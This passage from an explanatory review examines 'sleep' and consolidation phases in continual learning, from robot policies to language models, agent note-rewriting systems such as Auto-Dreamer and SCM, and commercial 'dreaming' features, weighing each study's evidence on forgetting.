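The four-point lead over plain sequential training is small, about 12 of 300 attempts (20 attempts per step, with three evaluation seeds). The seeds varied only the tests, so they don't show how much the result would change if the policies were trained again. Backward transfer improved more clearly, from −0.713 to −0.338, but plain training had slightly better pair reliability (0.129 against 0.117).

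Removing the sleep phase cut the success rate from 0.410 to 0.200, but much of this difference came from sleep repairing damage caused by the system's own waking method. The wake phase also trained the policy to match its old copies, and without sleep this version did worse than plain training.

For the surgical tasks, the system also keeps a complete working policy for every step. If the robot received a signal identifying the next step, it could run the matching policy and forget nothing, much as separate networks solve task-incremental learning. Sleep is useful here only because the robot has to work with one policy and without that signal.

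A frozen critic has learned from actions the robot tried, so its estimates become less reliable as the policy moves away from those actions. Sleep could then train the policy towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. After the last Meta-World sleep, the window-closing critic's estimates rose unusually far, although the robot still closed the window in 83% of attempts. On a physical robot, a frozen critic's estimates would also not reflect later changes to the machine, such as a worn gripper.

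The robot sleeps on a fixed schedule, after every skill from the second onwards, for at most 4,000 updates on the arm and 1,000 on the surgical tasks. The training program determines when a skill is complete. On the arm, the anchor also switches off after the final skill, which requires information about when training will end that a robot in use would seldom have.

Jayasinghe and colleagues tested the policy after each sleep, so their results don't show how well the robot performed just before sleeping. The wake-only version ended with almost no success on its earlier skills, which suggests that the robot could lose much of its earlier ability between sleeps. Testing every old skill at the end of each wake phase would show whether the robot could safely keep working until its next sleep.

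## Does sleep help language models keep what they learn?

Sleep phases have helped language models retain recent information, but few experiments check whether a model keeps its older abilities after it learns something new. Researchers also use "sleep" for different operations. Some systems change the model's weights, some change a temporary internal state, and some leave the model as it is and reorganise its written notes.

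A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text in its context window. The window holds a limited number of tokens, including the user's instructions and the conversation so far. A model can use a fact in its window immediately, which is called in-context learning, but loses it when the conversation ends or the text no longer fits. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, changes the model's weights, so its effects outlast the conversation. Companies seldom fine-tune a model continually while people are using it, because training is expensive and can cause catastrophic forgetting.

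Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that neither learning in context nor learning by changing weights is enough alone. Models become less efficient and less accurate as their contexts grow, and a model with frozen weights can't adapt to large changes in its users' needs. But frequent changes to the weights cause forgetting. Their proposed agent would learn quickly through an external memory and transfer that knowledge to its weights only occasionally, in periods without input. They have not built it, but the systems below each implement a part of it.

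### Passing knowledge to slower weights

*Language Models Need Sleep*, by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, describes the most complete sleep cycle. It builds on a model called Hope, which has several blocks of weights that update at different rates. One block might update every 1,000 steps, the next every 5,000 and the last every 10,000. A fast block picks up new information quickly but may overwrite it at its next update, so the system consolidates just before that happens:

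1. It calculates the fast block's next update without applying it.
2. It makes a copy of the model, the student, with that update in place and a small set of new weights in the next slower block. The model as it was before the update is the teacher.
3. The student trains to match the teacher's predictions on text that the two models generate. Only the new weights change.
4. The system applies the update to the fast block and clears any weights that earlier sleeps had added to it.

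Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Here it is a form of generative replay in which the language model generates the replayed text itself. Training also rewards the student when its continuation of the teacher's text has the same meaning as the teacher's, or nearly the same characters. Behrouz and colleagues added this reward because students often failed to use knowledge they had absorbed.

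With the three rates above, the fastest block consolidates ten times in 10,000 steps and the middle block twice. The slowest block has nowhere to pass its added weights, so they accumulate. Behrouz and colleagues suggest building the spare weights into the model from the start and switching them on as needed, so a model could eventually run out of them.

The comparison with sleep is at least partly mechanistic here. As in complementary learning systems theory, reactivation moves knowledge from a fast learner to a slow one without new input.

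In the second stage of sleep, which the paper calls dreaming, the model learns to write its own training data. It writes synthetic examples based on a given passage. The system keeps the examples that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones, and fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each. The model receives a reward when an example improves the performance of the copy trained on it.

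### Did the older learning survive?

Two of the experiments measured retention, and both used only the consolidation stage. In the class-incremental test, versions of Meta's Llama models learned to classify short texts, such as bank customers' questions, from three datasets with 150, 77 and 70 classes. Hope with sleep was more accurate on all three than in-context learning, EWC, Hope without sleep, and a method that combines in-context learning with a separate learner. The paper charts these results but doesn't state the scores.

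In the other test, the model learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages absent from its original training, into English. In-context learning nearly matched Hope when the model learned only one language, but its scores fell almost to the untrained level after the model learned both in sequence. Hope with three consolidation stages nearly matched its scores on each language alone, and versions with fewer stages kept less. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse than in-context learning on at least one of the languages. These results also appear only in a chart.

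The model kept one language while learning another, which is evidence of retention. But a sequence of two tasks is the shortest that can show forgetting, and the competing methods were weak. The image experiments showed that EWC barely beats sequential training when classes arrive in groups, and in-context learning loses whatever leaves the context window. Neither test included rehearsal of stored examples, so they don't show whether a model does better by replaying its own text than by replaying a few stored real sentences.

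A further experiment tested dreaming. The model studied passages and then answered questions without seeing them. SEAL is the earlier method on which Behrouz and colleagues based the dreaming stage. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Version | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
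| Full sleep | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Dreaming accounts for most of the improvement, adding 13 points with one passage and 10 with 200. Consolidation without dreaming beat ordinary fine-tuning by only 2 to 4 points. The model studied all 200 passages in a single training run, so the experiment measures how well it learned them, not whether later learning would damage them. On a set of visual puzzles, the model succeeded in 80% of attempts with sleep and 72.5% with SEAL, but with eight test puzzles and five attempts at each, the difference is three attempts.

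### Overnight training or repeated summaries?

When a long conversation no longer fits in the context window, many assistants use compaction, which replaces the older text with a summary. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) compared repeated compaction with training the model overnight in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*. They generated ten long conversations about software projects. In the compaction condition, each cycle summarized the text to a sixth of its length and then continued the project for about 60,000 more tokens. After three cycles, the model answered questions about the first conversation.

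Overnight, a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, listed the facts in all the conversations and wrote 20 short practice conversations about each one. A 7-billion-parameter model then trained on them with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction called an adapter. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a typical adapter is the product of two smaller tables, 4,000 by 16 and 16 by 4,000, so it has 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Training took about 8 hours on a consumer graphics card.

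The overnight model had to answer without seeing any of the conversations. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly:

| Condition | User's preferences | Corrected mistakes | Project facts | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training or context | 31.8 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Three compactions | 62.0 | 36.3 | 31.5 | 36.8 |
| Overnight training | 94.3 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 80.4 |
| Full first conversation in context | 91.1 | 93.0 | 89.3 | 90.1 |

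If every summary had compressed all text equally, three cycles would have shrunk 60,000 tokens of original conversation to about 280. But the score dropped to 43.2% at the first compaction and fell only slowly after that, so the later summaries must have favoured what the earlier ones had kept.

Compaction left a summary of roughly 12,000 tokens, while overnight training used the complete conversations and about 18,000 practice conversations. A fairer test of storing knowledge in the weights would let the untrained model look up the same extracted facts in a list, but the study didn't include this condition. Dennis and colleagues also chose the number of training passes based on scores on the test questions, which may have slightly inflated the result.

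More importantly for continual learning, the system trained a fresh adapter on all the conversations so far each time. Accuracy stayed between 80% and 82% as conversations accumulated, as expected from joint training. No adapter learned a new conversation after an old one, so there was no opportunity for catastrophic forgetting of earlier conversations. Dennis and colleagues did not measure general knowledge, coding ability or the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests after training. "Sleep" mainly refers to the schedule here, since the same training would work whenever the computer was free.

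### What later updates do to earlier ones

Dennis and colleagues argue that practising a fact in many phrasings spreads it over many weights, so that any later update disturbs it only slightly. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested a similar idea by teaching Qwen3 models twenty facts in sequence. Accuracy on earlier facts was substantially higher when later facts came with varied examples, but varying the examples for the earlier fact itself had no clear effect. This suggests that varied practice protects old knowledge by making new learning less destructive, rather than by storing the old knowledge more securely.

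*In-Cell Learning* (2026) provides a clearer test of replay. Developers often release models with every weight rounded to one of a small number of values, which saves memory. Many nearby values round to the same one, so a weight can move a little without changing the rounded file. *In-Cell Learning* keeps most weight changes within the range that rounds to the same value, called a cell. An 8-billion-parameter model learned six tasks this way, one after another. After five later updates, retention of the first task was 84.8% when earlier tasks were replayed alongside each new one, compared with 19.3% without replay. Total recall dropped by more than half in a matched run without replay.

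With rehearsal throughout and a consolidation after every second task, performance on each earlier task ended at 93% to 123% of its original level. But the model lost some general ability. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, fell by 13.7 points, including 8.2 after the first task. Three other general tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Rehearsing the six tasks evidently did not preserve everything the model had learned in its original training. A study of overnight learning that tests only the new facts would miss this kind of loss.

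### Thinking about a text before losing it

Despite its similar title, *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) is about something else. It consolidates information into fast weights, a fixed-size table of numbers that some models update as they read. Ordinary language models instead keep a record of every token in the window, called the attention cache, which grows with the text. A simple rule for fast weights S is

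S ← αS + βvkᵀ

where k is a key that marks where to store something, v is the value to store, α controls how much of the old table remains, and β controls how strongly the new entry enters. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.5, storing the value 10 under the key (1, 0) gives S = (5, 0). Storing 20 under (0, 1) then gives (4.5, 10), so a query with the first key now returns 4.5 instead of 5. Each new entry makes the older ones fade.

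A model can retrieve facts from such a table, but Lee and colleagues found that it struggles to reason about them once the original text has gone. Their remedy has three steps:

1. When the window is full, the model stops reading new text.
2. It makes several passes over the text in the window. Each pass updates the fast weights and starts from the result of the previous pass, so later passes can build on earlier reasoning.
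3. It clears the attention cache and continues reading. When it has to answer a question, it uses a single ordinary pass.

One test used rows of 24 ones and zeros that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The model read four rows, lost access to each in turn, and then had to give what the first digit of each row would be after 32 steps. It got about 10% right with the usual single pass, which is close to guessing, about 20% with two passes, and more than 30% with three or four.

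The benefit also appeared when models that had already learned language were given maths problems that were too long for the window and full of irrelevant text. On problems with six arithmetic operations, four passes raised one model's accuracy from 41.9% to 61.5%, and six passes raised another's from 74.2% to 81.2%. With a window of only 512 tokens, extra passes helped even on problems with two operations, raising accuracy from 59.6% to 90.5%.

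These experiments measure reasoning over long contexts, not retention across tasks. The fast weights start at zero for every problem, so they carry nothing over to the next. The ordinary weights change only during training, and Lee and colleagues did not check whether that training damaged other abilities.

The process broadly resembles sleep in that the model takes in nothing new while it moves information out of a temporary store. The comparison explains the gains less well, because the extra passes helped most on problems that needed many steps. This suggests that the passes work by allowing a longer calculation rather than by strengthening a memory through repetition.

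### Rewriting an agent's notes

A language agent is a model that takes actions, such as browsing websites, over many steps. Agents often keep written notes between sessions, which doesn't require changing the model's weights. With fixed weights, the model can't suffer catastrophic forgetting in the usual sense, but the agent can still lose a skill if a useful note disappears, becomes too vague, or becomes hard to find among the others.

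*Auto-Dreamer* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that periodically rewrites such notes. After each session, one language model adds a few short notes to a shared bank, and the agent later retrieves those that best match its current task. Every eight or ten sessions in two of the main tests, another model, the consolidator, reviews the notes that are new or that the agent has recently used. It can check them against records of the original sessions. It then replaces them all with a shorter set, so the agent can no longer retrieve anything the consolidator leaves out.

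The consolidator learned this job through reinforcement learning. Its reward rises with the agent's success rate on test tasks and with how much that rate drops when a random selection of notes is removed. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time with all the notes and 50% with some removed, the bonus is proportional to 0.1. Duplicates add no bonus because removing one makes no difference, and misleading notes lower the reward.

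Reviewing notes across sessions can help an agent. In one example, an agent had to find the animals with the longest and shortest lifespans. Its raw notes listed the longest-lived animal as a crocodile in one place and a sea turtle in another. The rewritten notes included an instruction to compare the available animals, and the agent succeeded in three steps.

To isolate the effect of consolidation, Ye and colleagues ran it once on a fixed bank of notes and then tested the agent on new tasks. ALFWorld consists of household chores in a text-based world, and ScienceWorld of simple experiments. ExpeL, which extracts lessons from past attempts, and Mem0, which stores individual facts, were the strongest competitors:

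| Notes | ALFWorld success (%) | Size (tokens) | ScienceWorld success (%) | Size (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 0 | 29.6 | 0 |
| ExpeL | 70.1 | 2,942 | 38.1 | 808 |
| Mem0 | 66.1 | 4,953 | 42.0 | 1,609 |
| Auto-Dreamer | 72.7 | 634 | 44.3 | 539 |

Auto-Dreamer beat the runner-up in each test by only two or three points, but its notes were far shorter. The comparison doesn't include the same notes before consolidation, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of consolidation. Ye and colleagues say that methods without a consolidation step used the starting bank of notes unchanged, but those methods' notes differ in size, which suggests that they did not all start from the same ones.

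A test with a growing bank separates the effect of rewriting the bank from the effect of training the consolidator that rewrites it. Even an untrained consolidator made the bank 6 to 11 times smaller than it was without consolidation. Training the consolidator raised success on ScienceWorld from 31.4% to 41.1%, but on ALFWorld only from 59.2% to 60.2%. On ScienceWorld, consolidating after every 10 sessions worked better than after every session or every 20, perhaps because one session offers too little to compare and 20 offer too much to handle at once.

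The training also caused a kind of forgetting. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. The untrained consolidator kept details of where such things were, while the trained one replaced them with general advice about examining objects, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk. Without this type of task, the trained version's lead on ALFWorld would have been 4.9 points instead of one. The experiments did not retest the agent on earlier tasks after each rewriting, so they do not show how often an agent loses a skill it had.

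In Auto-Dreamer, "sleep" refers to a useful division of labour between quick note-taking and slower review. But the agent does not have to be idle during the review, which another model could do while the agent works.

### Copying the stages of sleep

Shinde (2026), in *SCM*, followed biology more literally. SCM, short for Sleep-Consolidated Memory, uses a small language model to turn a conversation into a network of concepts with links of different strengths. It sleeps after an hour, or sooner if its recent memories become too varied or too many stored facts conflict. Each sleep has three parts:

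1. In the NREM stage, links between concepts that appeared together grow by 0.1 times the product of the concepts' importance scores. All links then shrink by 20%, as in synaptic downscaling.
2. In the REM stage, random walks through the network create new links between concepts.
3. Finally, the system deletes concepts with low scores.

During NREM, two concepts with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 add 0.072 to their link. The system then multiplies every link by 0.8, so a link of 0.5 becomes (0.5 + 0.072) × 0.8 ≈ 0.46 if it was replayed and 0.40 if it was not. If the same pair came up before every sleep, its link would settle at about 0.29, while unused links would shrink towards zero. The system therefore implements a biological idea as well as a schedule.

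The test of it was very easy. A user stated 22 facts outright over ten turns, and the system then had to recall them:

| Version | Facts recalled | Concepts stored |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 22 | 24 |
| Without NREM | 20 | 42 |
| Without REM | 22 | 26 |
| Without deletion | 22 | 72 |
| Simple similarity search | 19 | 55 |

The NREM stage changed the result by two facts, and the REM stage had no effect. All five runs gave identical results, so they amount to a single test. Shinde also tuned the importance scores on the same set of tests, and chose the deletion setting that removed the most noise while keeping every important concept. The reported amount of noise removed varies between 45 of 50 irrelevant concepts and 50 of 55. SCM reduced the amount of stored material without losing stated facts, but a ten-turn conversation can't show what happens to those facts after months of new ones.

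### Dreaming in deployed agents

AI companies now offer similar processes in their products. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released a research preview of "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and stored notes, finds patterns and edits the notes (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). Unlike compaction, which works within one conversation, dreaming can combine the experience of several agents (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *ChatGPT Now Builds Better Memory by 'Dreaming' Between Chats* (Torres, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI introduced a process of the same name that collects facts about ChatGPT users from their past conversations.

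Neither product learns through continual training. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) defines "agent memory" as what Claude retains from experience across sessions. This definition excludes changes to the weights, in-context learning and compaction, as 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) notes. Dreaming can therefore improve or worsen Claude's notes, but it doesn't change Claude's underlying abilities.

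*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic also tested note-taking in the video game Pokémon Red. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, won one badge and wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps, but many of the files soon went out of date. The newer Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies, plans and tested rules, and won four badges. This shows that more notes do not necessarily help, but the two models also differ in how well they play, and the test did not compare an agent that dreams with one that does not.

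Another episode from the same game is closer to a test of dreaming. Claude had written down the wrong location for a building and kept returning to the same trap because of the note. During dreaming, it compared the note with the log of the original session and corrected the mistake. It later got past that part of the game. This is one case, but it shows how a review can add hindsight to notes taken in the moment. The agent could have made the same correction in any later review, as long as it still had the log.
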